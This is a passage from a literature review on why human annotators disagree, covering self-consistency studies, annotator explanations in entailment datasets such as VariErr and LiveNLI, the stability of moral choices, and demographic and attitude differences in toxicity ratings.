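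One reason may be that it uses the same flip rate for everyone in a band. A self-disagreement rate of 29.1% could also arise if 58% of annotators answered at random and the other 42% always repeated their first answer. The average flip rate would then be 0.29 instead of 0.177, and most annotators would have no primary label to recover.

With more than two labels, the formula also assumes that an annotator who flips is equally likely to choose any of the other labels. This is doubtful for entailment, where someone who usually answers "entailment" seems more likely to switch to "neutral" than to "contradiction". Gordon and colleagues also assume that annotators' opinions don't change during labelling. They point out that an annotator who wavers might accept either label, but their scores count a classifier's answer as correct only if it matches the primary one.

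Asking an annotator twice also can't detect an error they make both times. Someone who misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time will give the same label, and the correction will treat it as a primary label.

### Self-consistency on other tasks

Researchers in language technology rarely ask the same annotator to label an item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported annotators' self-consistency, over half of them about machine translation. Most repeated the items within the same session, when annotators may remember their first answer. None mentioned that inconsistency might be informative and not just a sign of poor quality.

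Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items that the original annotators had disagreed about. Sixteen people labelled all 200 items and labelled them again two weeks later.

| Task | Two different people agree | The same person agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or objective) | 63.6% | 69.2% |
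| Textual entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |

On offensive language, two people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and one person disagreed with their earlier self 25.6% of the time. So only about a fifth of the disagreement between people reflects stable differences between them. On entailment, the share is about a third. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would be more consistent on social questions like offensiveness than on linguistic ones. The study used only 16 people and items chosen for being contentious, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary items, but they are a reason not to assume that every disagreement over toxicity comes from firm differences in standards.

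The experiment was also meant to test a way of diagnosing disagreement. An item would be subjective if annotators disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous, difficult or poorly annotated if they disagreed with themselves too. Two researchers judged which items were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their verdicts had no significant relationship to the agreement figures. However, the researchers' agreement with each other was low (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task), so their verdicts were unlikely to match the figures even if the diagnosis works.

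Annotators were about as consistent with themselves on hate speech as on offensive language. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had German speakers fluent in English label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who answered every attention check correctly gave the same label both times in 74.5% of cases, while different people agreed with each other in 64.2%. Half of the texts appeared in the other language, English or German, in the second round, but this didn't make people less consistent. The majority label was more stable than individual labels, staying the same for 88.4% of texts.

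Annotators varied widely around this average. The most consistent annotator repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20%. Someone choosing at random would repeat about half, so the least consistent annotator may have mixed up the two options, whose order the researchers had shuffled.

Experts can also be inconsistent when they repeat a task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had devised the labels.

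People are also inconsistent when they judge chatbots' answers, and developers train models on such judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and saw the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then trained and tested their model on only the "much better" pairs, which excluded the close calls, much as the PASCAL data had.

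### Asking moral questions ten times

Research on moral choices comes closest to the repetition Gordon and colleagues imagined. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. In the larger of two studies, six pairs appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the layout shuffled, so a person could face the same choice 20 times. The results cover the 52 people who completed at least half of the questions.

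People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs chosen to be easy, and 86% to 88% of the time on three chosen to be controversial. Answers to one of the controversial pairs split 53/47. If everyone had been equally torn over it, each person's more frequent answer would have made up only about 60% of their answers, but the actual figure was 86%. Most people clearly favored one answer, but different people favored different ones. Everyone saw the same facts in the same few lines, so this is good evidence that they applied different standards.

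The study also gives several reasons to doubt that carelessness caused the remaining instability:

- Careless people would make mistakes on easy pairs too, and there they went against their usual answer at most 1% of the time.
- After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs.
- On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair the average was 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers.

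The closeness of the choice did predict instability. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each fact about a patient, then added up the weights to give each patient a score. On the controversial pairs, people were less stable when their two scores were closer together (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). So someone can have a fairly steady standard and still waver when the choice is close.

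This is a problem for using self-consistency as a test of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators by showing them items twice and basing contracts on how often their labels match. This is reasonable for easy items, but on contested ones it would penalise conscientious annotators for changing their minds about difficult cases and reward anyone who applied a crude rule without thinking.

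### A changed mind, or no settled view

Some people may have changed their minds between sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 49% of ratings changed. Most changes were small, but 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma). Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, so the verdict stayed the same about three quarters of the time.

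Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such reversals matter only if people had no reason for them. Someone who thinks a dilemma over, or hears a good argument, ought to be free to revise their answer. But if a person says an act is right one week and wrong the next, and nothing has changed, at least one of those judgments is incorrect (assuming that such judgments can be correct at all). We can't dismiss either judgment by saying it came from a less informed or less competent judge, as we might if two people disagreed, because the same person made both.

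Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish considered changes from arbitrary ones. They repeated the kidney study with 404 people, over three to five sessions each. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often on harder pairs. The researchers also fitted a statistical rule to each person's 60 choices in each session, to see whether the rule changed along with the answers.

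For 55 people, individual answers were relatively unstable but the rule stayed much the same, as we would expect from close calls. For another 153, both the answers and the rule were relatively unstable. Those whose answers were steadier came to rely more heavily on the few facts they cared about most. They may have been working out what they believed, or grown tired and started taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, even with hundreds of them.

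The person may also have had no view to begin with. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave only weakly related answers when asked the same political questions at different times. He called answers with no opinion behind them "non-attitudes". Psychologists later argued that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

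In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to chatbot ratings. They found 44 cases in which the same person rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or evasive. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

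They based this classification largely on content. A large swing on a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. But careless clicking would produce the same swing. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. The kidney studies support this general point, but not the classification of any particular case.

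Removing inconsistent annotators can change the majority label as well as reduce noise. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale itself may partly explain this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who used this filter to improve quality would also be adopting a stricter standard of harm.

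Researchers need to know an annotator's reasoning to find out why their answer changed. Chew and colleagues describe how VariErr's annotators explained their entailment labels in writing, then returned two months later to judge the explanations.

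## Asking annotators for their reasons

A label that nobody else chose may be a mistake, or it may rest on a reading that the others would accept once they heard it. A one-sentence explanation from the annotator often shows which. In one entailment item, the first sentence says that people made little effort to convert the locals to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators labelled this "contradiction", but one also labelled it "entailment", explaining that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the annotator was evidently thinking of a different item.

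The example comes from VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues built to separate errors like this one from defensible disagreement (*VariErr NLI*, 2024).

### Standing by a label

Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew 500 items at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Four annotators, the paper's first author and three Master's students in computational linguistics, gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later (Chew and colleagues put the gap at two months), the same four people read all the pairs for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

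A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it stood by their explanation. The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each label once per item however many people chose it. Of these, 129 (14.7%) were errors and 749 (85.3%) were kept. Many of the kept labels are the only one on their item, so not all of them show variation. But items kept 1.5 labels on average, and since no item can have more than three, at least a quarter of the items must have kept more than one.

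Annotators withdrew a quarter of the "contradiction" labels and a fifth of the "entailment" labels, but only 6% of the "neutral" ones. "Neutral" may be easier to get right, or just easier to defend, since annotators can nearly always point to something the first sentence doesn't mention.

Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the pairs that the annotators who wrote them accepted. It reached 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The second increase is less impressive than it looks, because discarding what most annotators reject would raise agreement in almost any dataset.

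Under this definition of error, the person who chose the label decides whether it was a mistake. In another item, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text says cents, then rejected that explanation in the second round, so the label counts as an error even though two of the other annotators thought the explanation made sense. A label based on a misunderstanding counts as valid if the annotator defends it again a month later. Letting the other annotators decide also has a drawback. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) cites evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with.

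Unpopular labels are more likely to be errors, but most of the least popular ones are not. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators had chosen them, and 35 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. When they ranked the labels by how few of the other three annotators approved them, the top 100 contained 47 errors. With GPT-4, which also read the explanations, it contained 46.

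### Looking for causes in the sentences

Two years earlier, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, had looked for the causes of disagreement without asking the annotators. They read 450 items from ChaosNLI, along with 60 MNLI items that had no majority label, and sorted the likely causes into ten categories in three groups. Here is one sentence pair from each group, with the votes of the hundred annotators:

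- Uncertainty about meaning. Someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. Does Sir James think it's absurd? The vote was 63 for "entailment", 35 for "neutral" and 2 for "contradiction". It depends on how much one reads into a nod.
- Gaps in the instructions. Jahangir's wife built something for her father, who served as Mughal prime minister. The second sentence says that Jahangir served as prime minister. If both sentences are about the same prime minister, they contradict each other, but the two men could also have held the office at different times. The instructions didn't say what to assume, and the vote was 24 for "entailment", 45 for "neutral" and 31 for "contradiction".
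- Annotators' habits. The first sentence says that something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, North Carolina. The second says that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. This doesn't follow, but 68 people chose "entailment". Jiang and de Marneffe think that people lean towards "entailment" when the two sentences share many words.

An item can belong to several categories. On the items with a hundred labels, the two linguists assigned categories 508 times: 347 for uncertainty about meaning, 102 for gaps in the instructions and 59 for habits. They agreed fairly well on the 110 items that both coded (alpha = 0.69). But a possible cause of disagreement doesn't always lead to much disagreement. For example, 82 out of 100 people accepted that advances in electronics come in waves because technological advances do, even though technological advances need not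 be electronic.

Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that the same split in votes can arise in two ways. The annotators might all think it likely but not certain that Sir James agrees, and have trouble fitting this into three labels. Or an item might have two readings, with each annotator sure of the answer under the reading they have in mind.

### Reading what annotators wrote

These categories are linguists' guesses about what annotators were thinking. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, checked them against annotators' own explanations. In their dataset, LiveNLI, 48 native English speakers labelled 122 MNLI items, with at least ten annotators per item. Annotators could choose several labels and had to explain all their choices, which yielded 1,415 explanations. An older dataset, e-SNLI, had asked people to justify a gold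 label that others had chosen. This hides disagreement, and as *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) notes, people often get other people's reasons wrong.

The explanations showed a misreading in only six of more than 1,200 responses, on three items. In all six, the label differed from everyone else's on that item. This count misses any misreading that didn't show in the explanation, but on this evidence misreading accounts for very little of the disagreement.

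One of the researchers sorted the annotators' reasons into the earlier categories. The same kinds of reason appeared, but often on different items, and agreement with the linguists' earlier verdicts was weak (alpha was 0.30). The explanations also showed that annotators sometimes disagree because they judge different parts of the same sentence, a cause the linguists had not listed separately. In one item, the first sentence says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the second says that he has a very large pundit following because of that stance. Some annotators judged whether his following is very large, while others took that for granted and judged whether his stance explains it. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in 28 of the 122 items.

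Counting votes can also hide disagreement, because annotators who choose the same label may interpret the sentences differently, as they did in about 13% of the items. In one item, a speaker is sick of winter, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text is about winter, not summer, and another chose it because someone who hates winter probably loves summer.

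*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the explanations in LiveNLI and VariErr into eight types of reasoning, and also finds annotators who give the same kind of reason for different labels. Two annotators both object that the first sentence doesn't mention something, but one chooses "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They seem to understand the sentences the same way but disagree about what counts as a contradiction, so the cause looks like different standards, or a gap in the instructions, rather than ambiguity.

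Annotators also favoured different types of reasoning. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 16% and 20%. Annotators' labels only partly reflect these differences in reasoning. In VariErr, four annotators who chose the same label overlapped more in their types of reasoning (0.76, where 1 is complete overlap) than four who between them chose all three labels (0.50). In LiveNLI the gap was small (0.62 against 0.54).

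### Rewriting the ambiguous sentence

If annotators disagree because a sentence is ambiguous, removing the ambiguity should end the disagreement. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous, and for these, linguists wrote a clearer version of the ambiguous sentence for each reading.

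Nine people on Mechanical Turk first labelled an ambiguous pair as written. They then saw only the ambiguous sentence from the pair, with three paraphrases, and marked each paraphrase that gave a possible meaning of the sentence. Usually two of these were the linguists' versions, and the third was a distractor made by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. Finally, the annotators labelled the pair again with each paraphrase in place of the ambiguous sentence.

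Nine people labeled the pair "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple", in that order. Five chose "neutral" and four chose "contradiction". When the first sentence was reworded to specify that the two were married to each other, all nine chose "contradiction". When it was reworded to specify that they were both married, seven chose "neutral" and two chose "entailment". Across all the ambiguous pairs, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67 with the clearer wording.

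Annotators accepted the linguists' readings 96.7% of the time, and on average 93.7% of them accepted every reading of a sentence. So most people who gave "neutral" for John and Anna could presumably see the other reading as well, and the five-to-four vote doesn't represent two camps with rival views. (They were also rather generous, accepting the distractor 46.7% of the time.)

This is the closest thing in this literature to an experiment on the causes of disagreement, but Liu and colleagues chose these pairs for their ambiguity, so we can't infer from the result how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset is due to ambiguity. The annotators had also just compared the readings side by side, which made the contrast hard to miss. And a rewrite that removes an ambiguity can also remove disagreement that came from annotators applying different standards. In one pair, the first sentence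 says a study found that nearly half of Americans favour gun control, and the second says it found that half do. After "half" was changed to "exactly half", eight of nine people chose "contradiction". But they may all have understood "half" in the same sense before the change, with some being stricter about rounding.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that ambiguity should be treated as the central source of disagreement about entailment. Researchers can look for it in the text without knowing anything about the annotators or their instructions. Better instructions can fix the gaps in instructions that Jiang and de Marneffe identified, and some of the annotators' habits, such as relying on shared words, look more like errors. Ambiguity would remain, since it is part of the language itself. Jayaweera and Dorr want systems to detect an ambiguous pair,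 identify the type of ambiguity and write out the possible readings before deciding what follows from each.

Jayaweera and Dorr also say that ambiguity is the most common cause of disagreement, citing Jiang and de Marneffe's counts. This claim depends on renaming Jiang and de Marneffe's group "uncertainty in sentence meaning" as "ambiguity in sentence meaning". The group's largest category, with 165 of its 347 assignments, consists of cases like Sir James's nod, where annotators understand the sentence but are in doubt about Sir James. No rewording would settle that doubt without adding new information. Without this category, the group has 182 of the 508 total assignments, or 36%. Jayaweera and Dorr present no new data, and they acknowledge that there is no established method for distinguishing ambiguity from the other causes. I think they make a good case for studying ambiguity separately,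 but a weak one for treating it as the main cause.

### One truth or several

Chew and colleagues approach the causes statistically. They extend the idea of a personal truth into a model with five parts:

label = (μⱼ + δᵢⱼ) + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

As before, μⱼ is the shared truth about item j and δᵢⱼ is annotator i's settled departure from it. βⱼ is the item's difficulty for everyone, ρᵢ is the annotator's general tendency across items, and σᵢⱼₜ is noise on occasion t, such as a moment's distraction. The sum is a position on an underlying scale, which another function converts into the probability of each label.

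VariErr's second round gives them a way to test whether a task has one truth or several. Each judgment involves an item, the annotator who gave the label (the "labeler") and the annotator judging it. The model is

log-odds of acceptance = α + itemⱼ + labelerᵢ + judgeₖ + pairᵢₖ

where α is a baseline and the last term, the labeler–judge interaction, captures whether judge k is especially receptive to labeler i's explanations. If there is one truth and some items are just hard, the variance between items should far exceed the others. If there are several truths, the variances between labelers and between pairs should far exceed the variance between items, because people who think alike would accept each other's reasons.

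The estimates were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.02 for labelers and 0.23 for pairs. By Chew and colleagues' own rule, VariErr doesn't fit several truths better, because labelers and pairs together come to 0.25, about a quarter of the figure for items. They conclude that it does, partly because of the large variance between judges. A typical judge accepted a typical explanation about 90% of the time, and the estimate implies 77% for a judge one standard deviation stricter and 97% for a judge one standard deviation more lenient. The judges do differ, but perhaps only in how good an explanation has to be before it "makes sense" to them.

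The pair variance could reveal annotators who share a way of reading. However, the 16 pairs include each annotator judging their own explanations. If people favour their own reasons, this alone would create variance between pairs, even if no two annotators thought alike. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people might accept each other's reasons because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

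They also fitted separate models to two definitions of error. Under shared truth, a label is an error if it differs from the consensus, meaning the label whose explanations received the most approvals. Under individual truth, it is an error if the annotator later rejected their own explanation.

| | Shared truth | Individual truth |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Variance between annotators | 0.09 | 1.41 |
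| Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to others | 9.05 | 0.68 |

The second column measures how often annotators withdrew their explanations, and the variance of 1.41 means that some of the four did so much more than others. Chew and colleagues read this as evidence that disagreement comes from stable differences between annotators, but the column doesn't measure disagreement. An annotator who was careless in the first round and honest in the second would produce this result without holding any unusual views.

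The ambiguity predictor in the bottom row comes from the same judgments as the errors it predicts, so the row is weak evidence that ambiguity makes people depart from the consensus while leaving them more confident in their own labels. An item counts as ambiguous in this analysis if at least one annotator judged more than one of its labels valid, or if different annotators validated different labels. Suppose three annotators say "neutral" and one says "entailment". If the dissenter stands by the label, the item counts as ambiguous, with one departure from the consensus and no withdrawal. If the dissenter withdraws it and nobody else accepts it, the item counts as unambiguous, with one withdrawal. Both odds ratios follow this pattern, which would arise whatever had caused the disagreement. Chew and colleagues describe the predictor as a diagnostic and not a cause, but they still use the 0.68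 as support for individual truth.

VariErr has only four annotators, so any estimate of the variance between annotators is very imprecise. Even with an exact value for each person, a 95% interval would run from about a third of the estimate to nearly 14 times it. Nobody labelled the items twice either, so the two "occasions" in the shared-truth model are two ways of scoring the same labels, one of which takes the explanation into account. The model's estimate of momentary noise therefore doesn't measure the effects of fatigue or distraction. The framework is useful for planning a study, but we can't tell from VariErr whether entailment has one truth or several.

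### Recognising people by their reasons

Differences between annotators matter more if they persist from item to item. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a program could identify which of VariErr's four annotators had written an explanation, after training on their explanations of other items. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Using simple features such as length, quotation and words like "might", the program was right 50% of the time. Using a numerical representation of the label and explanation, with much of the item's content removed, it was right about 57% of the time. When it was given 50 of a person's explanations averaged together, it was right 96% of the time.

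The four annotators have recognisable habits, though a single explanation shows them only faintly. Some of these habits are in how they write rather than how they reason. The researchers removed whatever they could predict from the simple features and could still identify the annotators almost perfectly from groups of explanations, but what remained was not necessarily reasoning.

Predicting an annotator's next label is harder. Without examples of an annotator's work, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, matched that person's label on 47% of new items. After training on the person's labels and explanations, it matched 64%. Just over half of VariErr labels are "neutral", so always answering "neutral" would probably do slightly better than the model did before this training. Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning the task in general rather than how the individual labels.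 Further training, which rewarded the model for favoring one annotator's explanations over another's, made its output easier to attribute to the right person but didn't improve its label accuracy (63%).

### Reasons before or after the label

This evidence would be weaker if annotators chose labels intuitively and came up with reasons afterwards. VariErr and LiveNLI collect the label and the explanation together, which ensures that both come from the same person, but not that the reason came before the label.

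Riedler and colleagues' comparison of captions and photographs is consistent with people choosing either the reason or the label first. Among the 850 pairs of explanations the researchers classified, people changed both the label and the reason in 414, and rarely changed the label alone. This would be expected if reasons determine labels, but anyone who switches from "neutral" to "contradiction" also has to write a different explanation, whatever prompted the switch.

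*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment that prompted some annotators to draw on their own experience. These annotators cited different grounds from a control group but were about as committed to a single reading. Of their explanations, 71% allowed only one reading, compared with 64% in the control group, and 16.7% in each group acknowledged several. People can evidently be led to different grounds without becoming less sure, which is a reason for caution about trusting confident explanations.

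AmbiEnt provides better evidence that interpretation drives labels, because the researchers changed the reading and the labels followed. It doesn't show that people can accurately report which reading they had in mind. VariErr comes closer to testing the reasons themselves, since annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations after seeing everyone else's. But people also change their minds without seeing new reasons. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, annotators gave a different entailment label 27% of the time after two weeks. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because approving an old explanation is easier than choosing a label again. To measure the effect of seeing other annotators' reasons, VariErr would have needed a second group who reviewed only their own explanations.

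## Surveys comparing groups of annotators: toxicity

VariErr has only four annotators, so it can't show whether people label differently because of who they are or what they believe. Several toxicity surveys address this question by collecting labels from hundreds or thousands of people, asking about their age, race, religion, politics or moral views, and comparing the groups. Accidental errors tend to cancel out in a group's average, so a large and consistent gap between two groups suggests that they differ in their standards, their knowledge or their understanding of the question.

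### Seventeen thousand annotators

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk for the largest of these surveys, reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Annotators rated sets of 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The final dataset has 107,620 comments, each rated by five annotators.

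All five annotators gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments, so 85% show some disagreement. The researchers deliberately looked for contested comments, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary ones. They used Perspective, a classifier from Jigsaw that scores comments from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find them toxic. In a pilot, annotators agreed most on comments with very low scores and least on those in the middle and upper-middle range. Half of the final dataset therefore has scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 5% has scores below 0.1. The 85% also includes comments that four people called "not at all toxic" and one called "slightly toxic". Only about 7.5% of comments had strong disagreement, with ratings towards both ends of the scale.

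Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each trait affects the odds that a person calls a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 30% chance has odds of 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. For LGBTQ+ annotators, the odds were 1.64 times as high as for others. If other people call 30% of comments toxic, the odds for LGBTQ+ annotators are 0.43 × 1.64 ≈ 0.70, which is a probability of 41%. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for other traits.

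| Annotators | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic, if the comparison group's is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Have been targets of toxic content | Have not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parents | Not parents | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Have seen others targeted | Have not | 0.78 | 25% |

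Men and women did not differ significantly in how often they called comments toxic, and neither did liberals and conservatives. The figures don't show which comments each group called toxic, so two groups with the same odds could still object to different comments.

Carelessness could produce some of these gaps. Someone who picks one of the five ratings at random will choose "moderately toxic" or higher 60% of the time, so a group with more careless members would seem more sensitive. But random answers would raise a group's share from 30% to 41% only if more than a third of its members answered that way and nobody in the other group did. This is hard to believe, especially since the survey had an attention check.

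Annotators and Perspective often disagreed. Of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above, annotators judged only about half to be toxic (Kumar and colleagues give 45%, 50% and 51% in different places). Many of the worst mismatches involved swearing. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, and every annotator found it not at all toxic. Part of the gap comes from the cutoff for annotators' ratings. A comment counted as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", so if all five annotators found a comment slightly toxic, a high score from Perspective still counted as an error.

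### Thresholds for individuals and for groups

The annotators had also said which comments they personally would not want to see. Kumar and colleagues used these answers to test whether Perspective would work better if people could choose the score above which it hides a comment. Its decisions matched a person's preferences 37% of the time with one threshold for everyone and 68% of the time with a separate threshold for each person, which they report as an 86% improvement.

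Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. Setting a separate threshold for each age group improved accuracy by about 20%, the largest gain for any demographic trait. Separate thresholds for LGBTQ+ people and everyone else did not improve accuracy, despite the odds ratio of 1.64.

The 86% overstates how well personal thresholds work. Kumar and colleagues describe no test on comments other than those they used to choose the thresholds, and a threshold based on about 20 answers from one person will partly fit that person's mistakes. Group thresholds are based on many more answers, so they fit less noise, and this alone would make them look worse than personal thresholds.

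The single threshold was also a weak baseline. It hid most of the comments, and people wanted only 35% of those hidden. These figures imply that hiding nothing would have been right roughly 60% of the time, not far below the 68% for personal thresholds.

### Beliefs and dialect

Demographic categories are only a rough guide to what people think, so Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked annotators about their beliefs directly in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In their first study, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answered questions about seven attitudes, such as support for free speech and attachment to tradition. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (which both people and classifiers often mistake for toxic language), and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any social group.

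For the anti-Black posts, the best predictor was a scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. People who scored higher on it rated these posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The scale therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation between annotators in offensiveness ratings and about a third in racism ratings.

Annotators' own race mattered much less. On a scale of 1 to 5, Black annotators rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 on average and white annotators rated it at 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random Black annotator would give a higher rating than a random white annotator about 58% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

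These figures use each person's average over five posts, which reduces the effect of mistakes and of reactions to particular posts. Beliefs would predict a single label less well. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post, and higher scores on the same scale were again associated with lower ratings for anti-Black posts.

People who scored high on the scale rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist than others did (r = 0.09), so they were not simply more tolerant in general. Traditionalists found swearing more offensive (r = 0.25). The same person can be lenient about one kind of post and strict about another, so a single ranking from lenient to strict can't fully describe these annotators. Sap and colleagues had also expected white annotators to rate the posts in African American English as more toxic than Black annotators did, but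 found no significant difference.

One of the anti-Black posts says that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who denies that racial inequality exists may well agree, so the scale and the rating partly measure the same belief. This explains why the correlation is so strong, and it makes slips and ambiguity unlikely to be the main causes of the disagreement. These annotators probably understand the post in the same way but disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

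### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

Some researchers recruit annotators by identity because they think members of a group are the best judges of comments about it. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

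Overall, the pools barely differed. The odds that the control pool called a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 30% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 29% toxic. With 382,500 sets of ratings, even this gap was statistically significant. The gap between the control pool and the African American pool (an odds ratio of 0.986) was not. The pools differed more on whether a comment contained a threat, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

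Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap between LGBTQ+ people and others. One reason may be that Goyal and colleagues gave their annotators a definition of toxicity and accepted only those who scored at least 75% on a screening test, which would tend to make the pools' ratings more similar. All of their annotators were also between 18 and 35.

Small overall differences between pools could hide large differences on individual comments that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of a specialised pool and the control pool were at least one point apart on a four-point scale, and neither pool was consistently stricter. However, if individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.9, two groups of five annotators from the same pool would also differ this much about one time in ten. Much of the 12% could therefore be due to which five people happened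 to label the comment.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) matched annotators to posts more closely. Their 828 annotators, all living in the United States, labelled 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group in question and three outsiders labelled each post. A language model wrote the posts, and most also came with an invented conversation around them.

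Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. This figure is also hard to interpret, because there were only three people on each side. If a quarter of insiders and a quarter of outsiders would call a post toxic, the majorities of two such groups would still differ 26% of the time (2 × 0.156 × 0.844, where 0.156 is the chance that at least two of three people say "toxic").

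Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. The differences for posts about Latino and Mexican people were weak.

In Sap and colleagues' study, Black annotators gave higher ratings than white ones, which may seem to conflict with this result. But all the posts in that comparison were anti-Black, whereas fewer than half of the posts about Black people in ModelCitizens counted as toxic. Members of a group may be better at recognising both veiled insults and harmless remarks about it.

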